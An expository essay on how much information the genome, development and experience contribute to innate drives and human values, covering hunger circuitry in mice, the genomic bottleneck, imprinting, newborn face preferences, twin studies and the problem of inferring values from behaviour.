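If the egg and the womb supply so little, most of the information behind an innate drive must be in the DNA. DNA specifies the drive only indirectly. Genes encode proteins and RNA, which determine the types of nerve cell a brain contains. Each type makes its own molecules for connecting to other cells and exchanging signals with them. The resulting circuit turns a state of the body, such as an empty stomach, into a desire or an aversion.

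### From genes to hunger

Biologists have followed hunger through all of these steps in mice. Hunger depends heavily on AgRP neurons, a small group of cells in the hypothalamus named after agouti-related peptide, one of the signalling molecules they release. The hypothalamus lies deep in the brain and makes up about 0.3% of the human brain's volume. Adult mice starve if researchers destroy their AgRP neurons (Bouret, 2022, *Developmental programming of hypothalamic melanocortin circuits*).

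Whether a young cell becomes an AgRP neuron depends on transcription factors, proteins that attach to DNA and turn other genes up or down. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Dlx1/2 and Otp coordinate the production of hypothalamic GHRH- and AgRP-neurons*, studied three of them. AgRP neurons can't form without Otp. The other two, Dlx1 and Dlx2, attach to the Otp gene and turn it down, which favours GHRH neurons, a different type that triggers the release of growth hormone. When the researchers deleted both Dlx genes in this part of the brain, the GHRH neurons disappeared and the number of AgRP neurons seemed to rise. The mice were dwarfs and later became obese. They burned less energy than normal mice, as one would expect from extra AgRP neurons, but they didn't eat more, so hunger evidently depends on more than the number of AgRP neurons.

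Mitchell and Cheney describe genes as nodes in a network, where the strength of each connection depends on how tightly a protein binds to its target. The effect of Dlx on Otp is one such connection. *Single cell transcriptome analysis of developing arcuate nucleus neurons*, a study of the same part of the hypothalamus, found a panel of transcription factors that probably work together in this way. A few factors can label many cell types, since 12 factors that are each on or off have 2¹² = 4,096 combinations. But the genome also has to specify what a cell with a given label does.

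Genes specify innate drives partly by specifying how neurons connect. A growing nerve fibre carries proteins that bind to proteins on other cells, and some of these pairings attract the fibre while others repel it. In *Rewiring an olfactory circuit by altering the combinatorial code of cell-surface proteins*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025) changed the combination of proteins on the surface of a fruit fly neuron that detects a male scent and inhibits courtship between males. The neuron then connected almost entirely to a new partner, one that promotes courtship, and males courted other males much more. The change takes little information to describe. If a fly had 1,000 surface proteins to choose from, naming five of them would take at most 50 bits.

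Hormones also guide the wiring. Between eight and twelve days after birth, young mice have a surge of leptin, a hormone from fat cells, which makes fibres grow from the AgRP neurons and their neighbours. Bouret reports that these fibres develop abnormally in mice that can't make leptin. Treating the mice before they are 28 days old restores the AgRP connections, but later treatment does little. (Since leptin is the product of a gene, the surge isn't an extra source of information about what mice should want.)

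Leptin has a different role in adults. AgRP neurons have leptin receptors, and *Understanding how discrete populations of hypothalamic neurons orchestrate complicated behavioral states* explains that leptin makes these neurons less active. Ghrelin, a hormone from the stomach, makes them more active. An animal with little fat and an empty stomach therefore has active AgRP neurons, and it doesn't have to learn that this is a reason to eat.

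Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, switched these cells on directly in mice that had already eaten as much as they wanted. The mice's AgRP neurons contained a light-sensitive protein, so light from an optical fibre made the neurons fire. The researchers kept the light on for an hour with no food present, then turned it off and offered food. On the first trial, the mice ate nearly as much as they would have after a night without food. Even one minute of light raised the amount they ate in an hour from 0.14 to 0.34 grams. In another test, the mice pressed a food-delivering lever an average of 223 times, but pressed a lever that did nothing only 28 times.

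AgRP neurons stop firing within seconds when a hungry mouse sees or smells food, often before its first bite, so it was unclear how they could make the mouse eat. The delay between light and food tested whether the neurons' effect outlasts their activity, and it does. *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* attributes this to neuropeptide Y (NPY), another molecule the cells release.

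Thirst works differently from hunger. When Chen and colleagues stimulated thirst neurons in mice that had drunk their fill, the animals licked a water spout 508 times, compared with three times for controls. But an hour of stimulation before the water arrived had no effect on later drinking. The two drives share some machinery, but just replacing "food" with "water" in a description of hunger won't produce a description of thirst.

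### Why counting genes doesn't work

A natural way to measure a drive's complexity would be to count the genes that affect it. Changing one gene is sometimes enough to alter a drive. According to Bouret, the most common single-gene cause of human obesity is a fault in the receptor that AgRP acts on. Crosses between related species show that a few stretches of DNA can also alter quite elaborate behaviour.

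Oldfield mice dig long burrows with an escape tunnel, while their close relatives, deer mice, dig short ones without one. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, notes that young mice raised by foster mothers of the other species still build the burrows of their biological parents. Jesse Weber, Brant Peterson and Hopi Hoekstra (2013) crossed the two species and compared the hybrids' DNA with their burrows. Three regions of the genome affected burrow length, and one affected whether the mouse dug an escape tunnel. Oldfield mice, especially the fathers, are also more attentive parents. Andres Bendesky, Hoekstra and colleagues (2017) found 12 regions that contribute to this difference, some of which affected only one behaviour, such as building a nest.

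In a genome of three billion letters, specifying one changed letter takes about 33 bits, 31.5 for its position and 1.6 for the new letter. If a single changed letter accounted for the effect of each of the 12 regions, the whole list would take about 400 bits. The list describes only how to turn one species' parental care into the other's, for a decoder that already has a working mouse genome, so 400 bits is not the description length of parental care itself.

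Genetic mapping works by finding DNA that differs between the parents and seeing which differences go along with the behaviour. A gene that is identical in both species can't show up, even if no mouse could care for its young without it. Both species have nerve cells that respond to the smell and cries of pups, and the genes that build those cells may account for nearly all the bits. (The count of regions isn't exact even for the differences, since each region can contain many genes and a study of a few hundred animals will miss small effects.)

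The same problem arises with differences between people. If no genetic difference affected how much people disliked pain, genetic mapping would find nothing, and the dislike of pain would appear to take zero bits to specify.

### More synapses than bits

One could instead try to count the connections in the brain. This gives a far larger number, and Zador uses it to show that the genome can't contain a wiring diagram. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 synapses each, or 10¹⁴ synapses in all. Picking one neuron out of 10¹¹ as the target of a synapse takes about 37 bits. A full list of targets would therefore take

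10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits,

or about 460 terabytes, without recording how strong any of the connections are. That is some 600,000 times what one copy of the genome can hold, and more than five million times the larger estimate of its conserved share.

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* doesn't have this problem. It has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, so listing each synapse's target takes about 58,000 bits, and its genome could hold thousands of such lists. The wiring is nearly the same in every worm of an inbred strain.

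The genome has to specify a large brain's wiring with rules instead of a list of connections. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size. Zador calls the gap in size between the genome and a full description of the wiring the genomic bottleneck, and argues that it may be useful. A genome too small to record every detail has to use patterns that work in many places, and these are more likely to suit new circumstances. He points out that evolution could have given humans a bigger genome, since the marbled lungfish has one more than 40 times as large as ours. That is weak evidence that the bottleneck is an advantage, because what matters is how much useful DNA selection can maintain, and most of a very large genome may do nothing.

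The genome has to encode only what the brain can do without experience and its methods of learning. The genomic bottleneck doesn't limit what experience adds to the wiring.

### Large networks from small ones

Simple wiring rules produce grids and repeated modules, but it is less obvious that they can produce a circuit that performs a difficult task. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* using artificial neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on the strengths of connections between simple units. A small network represented the genome and generated the connections of a much larger one.

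Every unit in the large network has a label, a short string of binary digits. The small network receives the labels of two units and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on all the pairs produces the whole large network. To find a good small network, the researchers repeated a cycle:

1. Train the large network on its task for a short time.
2. Train the small network to reproduce the large one's connection strengths as closely as it can.
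3. Replace the large network with the version that the small one generates, and start again.

For handwritten digits, they ran 500 of these cycles and then tested the generated network without further training. Its performance stood in for an animal's abilities at birth.

| Task | Compression | Score when generated | Score of a fully trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| recognising handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
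| recognising handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| sorting photographs into 10 categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| playing BeamRider, a video game | 492-fold | close to trained | |
| making a simulated cheetah run | 4.9-fold | close to trained | |

Guessing would score 10% on the first two tasks. BeamRider performance remained excellent up to about 3,500-fold compression. The networks that learned to run without a bottleneck often tumbled along on their heads or slid on their backs, while the compressed ones ran normally. The compressed networks also adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by half.

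Compression didn't always help with new tasks. A network generated for digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from random connections. The results were better for a network generated for photographs, which learned to recognise house numbers as fast as one that started with every connection from the trained original.

These experiments show that a network can be much larger than the shortest description of a network that does the same job. The small network for digits has 1,973 adjustable numbers, compared with 636,010 in the large one. At 32 bits each, that is about eight kilobytes instead of 2.5 megabytes. This comparison leaves out the layout of the large network, which is part of the decoder, and for photographs the researchers chose a layout that already suits images. Accuracy also falls from 98% to 94%, which triples the number of errors.

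A compression ratio of 322 is far below the 600,000 that a list of human synapses would need. Shuvaev and colleagues argue that larger networks could be compressed more, because the labels grow only with the logarithm of the number of units. This shows that a small network could address a very large one, though the small network may need to be much bigger to make the large one useful. They also concede that their training method isn't biologically realistic, because what the large network learns passes directly into its "genome".

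In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), a small network generates modular networks that perform as well as directly trained ones and have far more compressible connections. Direct training on the simpler of the paper's two tasks produced modules with less compressible internal connections. So a trained network can look complicated even when its task is simple, and the same could be true of a brain. Measuring the circuit for a drive therefore gives at most an upper limit on the drive's complexity.

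### A steering system and a learning system

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, divides the brain into a learning system and a largely innate steering system. The learning system, which includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum, produces little of use at birth and improves with experience. The steering system, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, runs reflexes and supplies the rewards and other signals that train the learning system. In an essay for Asterisk, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone writes that squirrels and humans have learning systems with much the same structure, but squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn social deception because their steering systems reward different things.

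The steering system has its own sensory processing. Visual signals, for instance, go to both the cortex and the superior colliculus, a mostly innate structure that quickly detects movement, faces and threats. A mouse can therefore react to a dark shape looming overhead without having learned what a hawk is. How innate signals become attached to learned ideas is a separate problem.

On this picture, most of the bits for innate drives should be in the steering system, which is less than a tenth of the brain. The best evidence comes from brain cell atlases. To make one, biologists record which genes are active in each of millions of cells and group cells with similar patterns into types. The first atlases of the whole mouse brain appeared in 2023 and identified thousands of types. The greatest variety was in the hypothalamus, the brainstem and other deep regions, although many neuroscientists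 had expected it to be in the cortex.

*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), a review of this work, compares the number of neurons in each region with the number of cell types. If T is the number of types and N the number of neurons, each system roughly follows a power law,

T ∝ Nᵇ,

but with a different exponent b. In the learning system b is below one, so larger regions contain mostly more copies of the same types. In the steering system b is above one, so the number of types grows faster than the number of neurons. To see how much this matters, suppose the exponents were 0.5 and 1.5. A region with ten times as many neurons would then have about three times as many types in the learning system and 32 times as many in the steering system.

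Making more copies of a standard part requires little new information, which would explain how the human cortex could double in size relative to the chimpanzee's in six million years. A new drive or reflex needs its own inputs, outputs and timing, and therefore, according to the review, its own cells.

The review interprets the steering system as a complex reward function, the rule that defines success for a learning machine. The chess program AlphaZero has a very short one, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, while animals have a long list of separate pleasures and aversions. Stimulating particular groups of cells in rodents can produce thirst, itch, nausea, the feeling of needing air, or something like the experience of being alone. In human patients, electrodes in the hypothalamus and midbrain have produced despair, shame and reckless generosity.

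It is unclear how much of this variety concerns values. Swallowing requires a circuit that contracts dozens of muscles in the right order and coordinates them with breathing. The review uses this example to explain why the steering system needs so many cell types, and estimates that there are hundreds of such behaviours. But a circuit for swallowing isn't a preference, and no one has worked out what share of the cell types serves reflexes and what share serves drives.

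The steering system also changes during life, as puberty, body fat and social rank alter the strength of its drives. The review compares these changes to updating the variables in a program whose rules stay the same. That seems right for puberty, which follows an inherited schedule, but it is less clear for changes that depend on winning fights.

The number of cell types also can't be read directly as a number of bits, because it depends on how finely biologists divide the cells, and two types may differ in only a few genes. A rough conversion can assume that the brain has 4,000 types, that 3,000 of them are in the steering system, and that each of these needs ten partner types and ten receptors. Naming one of 4,000 partner types takes 12 bits and naming one of 100 receptors takes seven, so each steering type takes 190 bits and all 3,000 take 570,000 bits, or about 71 kilobytes. This total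 covers reflexes as well as drives, and it assumes a decoder that can already build a cell of each type and a body for the cells to control.

The atlases are good evidence that innate information is concentrated in the steering system, though how that information is divided between drives and reflexes is unknown. However, the atlases cover mice. The review also isn't independent support for Byrnes's theory, because its idea of the two systems comes from him. Marblestone, who is sympathetic to the theory, calls it "far from validated in its details".

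### A few thousand lines of pseudocode

Byrnes also guesses that reasonably complete pseudocode (a program written for people to read) for the human hypothalamus might run to a few thousand lines, and certainly not to millions. He has low confidence in this figure.

The guess came from looking at what AgRP neurons do, much of which fits in a few lines:

- If the stomach is empty, eat more.
- If there is plenty of body fat, eat less.
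- If undernourished, save energy and put off reproduction.
- If undernourished, tolerate more pain, because finding food is more urgent than resting an injury.

The hypothalamus contains dozens of such groups of cells, and perhaps hundreds. At ten lines each, 300 groups would take 3,000 lines. Byrnes also took into account that only about 25,000 genes build the entire brain and body, which leaves little room for millions of separate rules.

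Suppose the program has 3,000 lines of 40 characters each. At eight bits per character, that is 960,000 bits, or 120 kilobytes. A reader who could predict the text as well as Kolmogorov's guessers predicted literature would need only 0.9 to 1.4 bits per character, or 108,000 to 168,000 bits in total. A reasonable conversion is therefore between 100,000 and a million bits. At 50 lines to a page, the program would fill about 60 pages, compared with the single page of Python in Yudkowsky's example. It would still take up less than 0.2% of the larger estimate of conserved DNA.

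The program leaves out the brainstem, which also contains innate rules. It includes much that few people would call a value, such as how concentrated urine should be. The omission makes the program too short as a description of innate values, while the extra material makes it too long, and the sizes of these errors are unknown.

The larger uncertainty is about the decoder. Like "maximise pleasure", the line "tolerate more pain" is short only for a reader who already knows what the terms mean. In a mouse, AgRP neurons increase pain tolerance by releasing neuropeptide Y in a part of the brainstem where cells that respond to injury have receptors for it. A growing embryo can use this mechanism because other genes build these cells, their receptors and the nerves that carry damage signals from the skin. An ordinary computer has none of these, so the 3,000 lines would have to include definitions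 of pain, hunger, food and fatigue, which could easily be longer than the program itself.

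## From innate drives to adult values

Hunger, thirst and pain start from signals that every human body produces. Adults also care about justice, their friends and what other people think of them. People have to learn these concepts, and each brain organizes what it learns differently, so it isn't obvious how genes could make anyone care about these things.

### Why genes can't simply reward a thought about justice

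AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that genes can't directly tie rewards to learned concepts. Every embryo builds the retina in the same place, so a growing brain can connect an innate face detector to it and let the detector trigger a reward. The concept of being cheated has no such fixed location. It is probably a pattern of activity in the cortex, and nothing determines which cells will carry it until the person learns it. Even the broad region that handles language varies from person to person.

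Turner took the argument from AI. Suppose engineers want an AI to value trees and expect it to learn a good concept of a tree. Before training, they can't write code that reads how many trees the AI believes there are, because they don't know which parts of the network will represent trees, or how. Genes are also in place before any learning starts, so Turner inferred that genes can't specify a circuit that fires when someone thinks about death, family or a rival's status.

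He concluded that at least one of these must be true:

1. There is a way to locate learned concepts that AI designers could use too, and evolution found it.
2. Evolution found a way that AI designers can't copy.
3. Genes can't refer directly to most of the concepts people care about.

Turner favoured the third. He put the chance that genes refer directly to several such concepts at about 4%, then 8%, and finally 3%. He made the last change partly because of a 1950s critique of calling behaviour innate, which cited earlier research tracing chicks' pecking to movements inside the egg.

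One could object that concepts might form in predictable places relative to each other, with detectors for edges first, then shapes, then people. Turner replied that people blind from birth develop very different functional areas in the brain. A circuit that relied on the concept of a person being where it is in sighted people would miss it in blind people, yet blind people also care about others. So either no such circuit exists, or it isn't what makes people care about others.

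This is a good argument against fixed addresses, but genes could also pick out a concept by examples. If a brain had a few innate samples of what trees look like, it could search for the cells that responded to them most strongly, wherever those cells were. A participant in the discussion suggested that genes might pick out death in a similar way, as the thing that follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep and stops others from acting. The reply was that illness and sleep are themselves learned concepts, and that children often have to be told that death isn't a long sleep. People may also fear death simply because it would end everything else they value, which would require no innate reference to death.

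Turner thought the argument showed that the innate machinery is relatively simple, consisting mainly of learning rules, their settings and some reward circuits. That is plausible, but the machinery could still have a long description. A list of 10,000 crude cues, none referring to a learned concept, would fit his third option. The word "directly" is also vague. Another participant pointed out that whether genes "specify" something depends on the encoding, and suggested asking about the conditional complexity of the brain given the genome.

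### How a learned concept could acquire innate value

Jan Kulveit, another AI alignment researcher, thinks the problem is mostly an illusion. Long before animals had a cortex, they had circuits that kept them fed, away from danger and interested in mates. When newer brain areas evolved, they received signals from these circuits and learned to predict those signals. Thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon sets off the old bodily fear response because the learned model of the world includes that response. On this view, learned concepts are connected to the drives from the start, so genes have little left to locate.

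This explains fear and hunger well, and it adds few bits, since the genome already has to specify the older circuits. Turner agreed that his essay should have discussed it but asked for evidence that it also explains abstract concepts. He didn't see how signals from the body would make love for one's family any easier to specify.

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, proposed that a crude innate detector stands in for the concept until the brain has learned it. The detector only has to pick out roughly the right things during a critical period. A learned circuit trains on whatever the detector selects and then takes over. In a chick, the detector might respond to anything large, nearby and moving, which is normally the mother. Sexual attraction could begin with innate responses to faces and body shape, with another circuit turning it off for people familiar from childhood,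 who are probably relatives.

Cannell's proposal predicts that in an unusual early environment, the learned circuit will attach to the wrong thing, as when a chick follows a human or siblings raised apart are attracted to each other. Turner accepted that such detectors exist, but pointed out that these examples all start from something the senses can pick up. He couldn't think of a crude cue that would reliably identify being cheated.

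Byrnes, who divides the brain into an innate steering system and a learning system, has the most detailed proposal. His *Neuroscience of human social instincts* describes how compassion might work:

1. Innate detectors respond to simple signs of another person, such as a face, a voice or eye contact, and turn on a signal that means roughly "thinking of a person".
2. A learning circuit finds out which thoughts tend to accompany this signal. After that, the mere thought of an absent friend can turn it on.
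3. The signal makes the brain ignore its own bodily feelings for a fraction of a second. Any feeling that the cortex represents at that moment is then one it associates with the other person, such as stress if she looks stressed.
4. A second learning circuit, trained on one's own feelings, converts this into a signal of pleasure or displeasure that the innate circuits can use.
5. If the other person counts as a friend, her pleasure is rewarding. If she counts as an enemy, her displeasure is.

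The same circuit could make people care about their reputation. It is most active when someone makes eye contact with you or says hello, and that person is usually thinking about you at those moments. You therefore often come to find it rewarding when that person is pleased with you in particular. Byrnes doesn't propose a separate circuit for justice, and expects concern for justice to develop from social instincts like these.

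He is very confident in the innate detectors and the learning circuits, fairly confident in the brief shift of attention, and much less confident in the compassion circuit, which he calls oversimplified at best. If the compassion circuit is roughly right, its wiring takes few bits to describe. With 4,000 types of nerve cell to choose from, naming both ends of a connection takes 24 bits, so if the circuit needs 50 connections between types, they take 1,200 bits. This estimate excludes the detectors and the learning circuits, and it applies only to a decoder that can already build the cells.

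### Imprinting in chicks

In imprinting, a newly hatched chick becomes attached to a conspicuous object, usually its mother, just by seeing it. According to *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting*, 15 minutes of exposure can be enough, and in laboratories chicks become attached to plastic cylinders and shapes on a screen.

According to the review *Visual Imprinting in Birds* (McCabe, 2019), the best evidence that chicks have both an innate preference and a separate learning process comes from experiments that damaged their brains. When researchers destroyed a small forebrain region that stores what a chick learns in imprinting, chicks trained on a coloured box lost their preference for it, but those trained on a stuffed jungle fowl kept part of theirs. Further experiments showed that inexperienced chicks approach the arrangement of features on a head, and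 that a stuffed duck or polecat attracts them as much as a hen. *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns* reports that chicks hatched in darkness preferred moving dots that traced an animal's walk, even when the animal was a cat.

Such a crude detector is useful because chicks normally hatch near a hen and not near a polecat. It also takes few bits to specify. The genome does not describe the chick's particular mother, and the chick learns what distinguishes her from other hens by looking at her. Chicks seem to seek out those details. After 15 minutes with a coloured object, they pressed a pedal to see a different colour, but after an hour they chose the familiar one. McCabe suggests that this brief preference for novelty helps a chick learn its mother's appearance from several angles.

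Ducklings can imprint on something more abstract than a colour or a shape. Those that had followed an object made of two matching parts later preferred new objects whose parts also matched, and those trained on mismatched parts preferred mismatched ones. No gene had to specify where the duckling's brain would represent "same" or "different". This supports Cannell's general idea, although the ducklings could see the relation in the object itself, and being cheated usually isn't visible in that way.

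A learning system can produce something like imprinting with even less innate help. *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents* (2021) raised simulated animals whose only reward was for curiosity, or encountering things they couldn't yet predict. They came to prefer the object they grew up with, but only if their learning stopped after an early period. Otherwise they kept looking for novelty. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) raised chicks and machines in matching environments, and only some of the machines imprinted. A general motive and a time limit on learning can therefore partly explain imprinting, but real chicks imprint more reliably, presumably because of something innate.

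### Newborn babies and faces

Babies also seem to start with a crude face detector. In *Visual following and pattern discrimination of face-like stimuli by newborn infants* (1975), Goren, Sarty and Wu tested 40 newborns with a median age of nine minutes. The babies turned their heads and eyes further to follow a simple drawing of a face than to follow scrambled versions or a blank outline. The result was controversial, partly because one-month-old babies showed no such preference.

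*CONSPEC and CONLERN* (Morton and Johnson, 1991) reports a replication with 24 babies, on average 37 minutes old. An experimenter who couldn't see which drawing she was holding moved it slowly in an arc around each baby. The babies' eyes followed the face through 48 degrees, the scrambled face through 40 and the blank through 21. Most of the difference between the face and the blank thus came from the presence of features, and arranging them as a face added eight degrees.

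In a different test, which measured how long babies looked at still pictures, five-week-olds showed no preference, while ten-week-olds looked longest at the face. At 19 weeks, 12 of 15 babies looked at the face least. Morton and Johnson explain the early gap with two mechanisms. An innate one directs newborns' attention towards faces, and another learns what faces look like and begins to guide looking at about two months. *Newborns' preferential tracking of face-like stimuli and its subsequent decline* supports this, because the tendency to follow faces fades during the second month, just as the learned preference appears. However, *Development of Attention to Faces during the First 3 Years* cautions that studies may miss a preference between one and three months because very young babies vary so much.

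Even a baby a few minutes old has probably glimpsed a face, so Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues (2011), in *The Evolution of Social Orienting*, showed the same kind of pictures to babies and to chicks that had never seen one. Each photograph of a woman's face was paired with a scrambled image that matched it in colour and fineness of detail. Thirteen newborns, one to five days old, spent 78% of their looking time on the face. Of 40 chicks, 29 approached the face first and 11 the scrambled image, and 71% of the time the chicks spent near either picture was near the face. The chicks' preference can't have come from experience with faces, though they saw only one pair of pictures.

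*Face detection mechanisms* (Kobylkov and Vallortigara, 2024) describes nerve cells in these inexperienced chicks that respond strongly to three dark blobs arranged like two eyes and a beak, and much less to the same blobs upside down. The evidence from monkeys is mixed. In one experiment, monkeys raised without seeing faces didn't develop the usual face areas in the cortex and showed no interest in faces. *The domestic chick as an animal model of autism spectrum disorder* cites another in which face-deprived monkeys preferred faces. Kobylkov and Vallortigara suggest that an innate detector elsewhere in the brain may direct attention to faces, and that the cortical areas need the resulting experience to develop.

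Three blobs can be described very briefly to a brain that can already see. Specifying each blob's position on a grid of 256 takes eight bits, or 24 for all three, and their size and darkness might take another 20. Recognising hundreds of friends and reading their expressions requires far more information, but most of it comes from looking at people. These experiments support the first step of Byrnes's account and the general idea of an innate detector that guides learning. They don't test whether the later steps produce compassion, and nobody has shown an equally simple starting point for a sense of justice.

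### What experience adds to the genome

The genome bound limits innate values because nothing else in development supplies much information. That isn't true of adult values. Let w be the values of a particular adult, e everything that person has experienced, including their culture, and r the chance events in their development. As before, g is the genome and D the egg and its surroundings. For a decoder that already has e and r, the bound still holds:

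K(w|D, e, r) ≤ |g| + c.

Here c again covers the instruction for picking out the values. If the sender has to supply the experience and the chance events as well, the limit becomes

K(w|D) ≤ |g| + K(e) + K(r) + c,

apart from a few bits to mark where each part ends. A short innate rule can let in any amount of information through e. "Try to please the people around you" has different results in a monastery and on a trading floor, and the rule's length doesn't limit how much the two sets of values differ.

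To roughly estimate e, suppose a child hears 10,000 words a day for 20 years, or 73 million words in total. That is about 440 million characters including spaces. At the 0.9 to 1.4 bits per character that Kolmogorov reported for literary texts, those words would contain 49 to 77 megabytes, about as much as the conserved share of the genome. Everyday talk is more repetitive than literature, and most of it doesn't affect values. But the estimate leaves out everything the child sees and does, so there is no reason to treat experience as a small correction to the genome.

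How much of this anyone has to send depends on whose values they are describing:

| Source | Example | How often the sender supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| genome | a liking for sugar | almost all of it once for everyone |
| experience that nearly everyone has | being fed by someone as a baby | once for everyone |
| culture | which foods are disgusting | once per community |
| personal experience | a particular friend | once per person |
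| chance in development | small differences between identical twins | once per person |

A description of what nearly all adults value needs only the first two rows. The second may add little to the description's length, because much of it follows from facts a decoder might already have, such as that babies are helpless and that people can talk. The values humans have in common could therefore be little more complex than their innate drives, even if a full account of one person's values would be much longer. Morton and Johnson make a similar distinction when they call an ability innate if it depends on the environment typical of the species and not on an individual's own.

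It is easy to put something in the wrong row. In the best-known version of the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look different in length because one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other inwards. In the 1960s, Marshall Segall and colleagues tested people from 16 societies. American undergraduates needed one line to be about a fifth longer before the two looked equal, while San foragers in the Kalahari showed no measurable illusion. One explanation is that people who grow up around buildings with square corners learn to see lines this way. If something so basic can depend on where people grow up, a value that looks universal may also come from experience that only some societies provide.

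It is also uncertain how far culture changes what people value. One participant in the discussion of Turner's argument suspected that people mostly follow social incentives without adopting their culture's values. For example, some people keep a religious fast only because they have learned that their neighbours would disapprove if they didn't, while others value the fast itself and would keep it even if nobody else were around. Nobody knows what proportion of people belong to each group.

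Many of the bits that chance adds to an exact description make no difference to what the person wants. When chance does affect a value, for example by making one twin slightly more timid, a rough description of the effect may take only a few bits.

### What twin studies measure

Twin studies seem to offer a direct way to divide values between genes and experience. Identical twins share essentially all their DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genetic variants that differ between people. If identical twins are more alike in some respect, genes are a likely reason. Let I be the correlation between identical twins and F the correlation between fraternal twins. The simplest method divides the variation between people into three parts:

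- genes: 2(I − F)
- environment that twins share, such as their parents' home: 2F − I
- everything else, including personal experience, chance and errors of measurement: 1 − I

The first part is called heritability. In 2005 the political scientists John Alford, Carolyn Funk and John Hibbing applied this method to thousands of American twins, who had said whether they agreed with 28 short phrases such as "school prayer" and "death penalty".

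| Measure | Genes | Shared environment | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| overall conservatism | 43% | 22% | 35% |
| average for a single phrase | 32% | 16% | 53% |
| party affiliation | 14% | 41% | 45% |

The middle row adds up to 101% because of rounding. The figures for conservatism correspond to correlations of about 0.65 for identical twins and 0.435 for fraternal ones. The family home affects which party a person supports more than it affects their general outlook, which makes sense because no gene could specify the Republican Party.

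A 1992 study by Lauren Keller, Thomas Bouchard and colleagues found that genes accounted for about 40% of the variation in work values, such as how much people care about achievement or comfort in a job. The study used twins who had grown up apart, so a shared home couldn't explain their similarity. This figure is ordinary for a human trait. In 2015, Tinca Polderman and colleagues combined some 50 years of twin studies and found an average heritability of 49% across all traits.

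The method overestimates heritability if people treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect their values. It underestimates heritability if parents are genetically similar, as they may be when people marry those with similar politics, because fraternal twins then share more than half of the relevant genetic variants.

But heritability measures how much of the variation among people comes from genetic differences, so even a perfect estimate of 40% wouldn't mean that 40% of the bits in a person's values come from the genome. Suppose genes contribute four units of variation to some value and the environment contributes six, so heritability is 40%. If schools became more alike and the environment's contribution fell to three units, heritability would rise to 4/7, or 57%, even though nobody's DNA had changed.

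Like genetic mapping, twin studies miss whatever everyone shares. *Newborn chicks show inherited variability in early social predispositions for hen-like stimuli* compared three breeds of chick. In their first five minutes of visual experience, chicks preferred a stuffed hen to a scrambled one, with no significant difference between breeds until later in the test. A study of inherited differences between breeds would detect the later divergence but miss the initial preference.

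Similarly, an answer on a five-point scale in a questionnaire about justice takes less than three bits to record, whether genes or upbringing cause the differences between people's answers. Respondents need a concept of justice to understand the question, but if they all have the same one, it contributes nothing to heritability, even if describing it takes millions of bits.

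## Dividing behaviour between values and a planner

Questionnaires measure values well only if people describe themselves accurately. An observer could instead infer people's values from their behaviour, but this requires an assumption about how values lead to action. If a man buys chocolate at a railway station, he may want the chocolate, or he may want to eat less of it and have given in to temptation, and the observer can't tell which from the purchase alone.

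The planner is the procedure that turns a person's values into behaviour, including any errors and biases. It is a decoder, with values as the message and behaviour as the output. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, try to infer values from behaviour. Most of their methods assume that people choose the best available action, perhaps with some random error. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could infer without knowing the planner in advance.

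Their model has four parts:

- A policy, π, gives the action a person would take in every possible situation. A situation can include the person's whole history, so a policy can cover moods and memories.
- A reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1. It represents the person's values.
- A planner, p, takes in a reward function and produces a policy.
- A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π.

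Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching the person for longer can't help.

If the planner can be anything, every reward function fits every policy. To prove this, take any policy π and any reward function R, and let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π, so the pair (p, R) is compatible with π.

An AI that acted on the wrong reward function could do a lot of harm. The regret of a policy is how far its score falls short of the best possible score. For any policy, there is some reward function on which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible. The proof uses the reward function with the widest gap between its best and worst possible scores, along with a copy whose sign is reversed. Reversing the sign turns every gain in score into an equal loss, so a policy's regrets on the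 two functions add up to the whole gap, and at least one of them must be half the gap or more.

### Three strange pairs and a toy agent

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three pairs that fit any policy:

- **The indifferent pair.** The planner always produces π, and the reward function is zero everywhere. The person wants nothing and just behaves this way.
- **The greedy pair.** The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. The person wants to do exactly what they do.
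- **The double negative.** The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. The person hates everything they do and always makes the worst choice.

To see how these pairs divide up the bits, suppose the man at the station has only two states, hungry and full, and two actions, buying chocolate and walking past. He buys it in both states, so recording his behaviour takes two bits. His friends would say he wants chocolate when he's hungry, but that when he's full he would rather walk past and buys it out of habit.

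The table compares five pairs that all produce this behaviour. Naming one of five kinds of planner takes three bits. Specifying the values takes one bit for each state in which they matter, to record which action is better.

| Planner | Values | Bits for planner | Bits for values | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always buys, whatever the values | none | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| always buys when hungry, follows the values when full | buying is better when full | 5 | 1 | 6 |
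| follows the values | buying is better in both states | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| does the opposite of what the values favour | walking past is better in both states | 3 | 2 | 5 |
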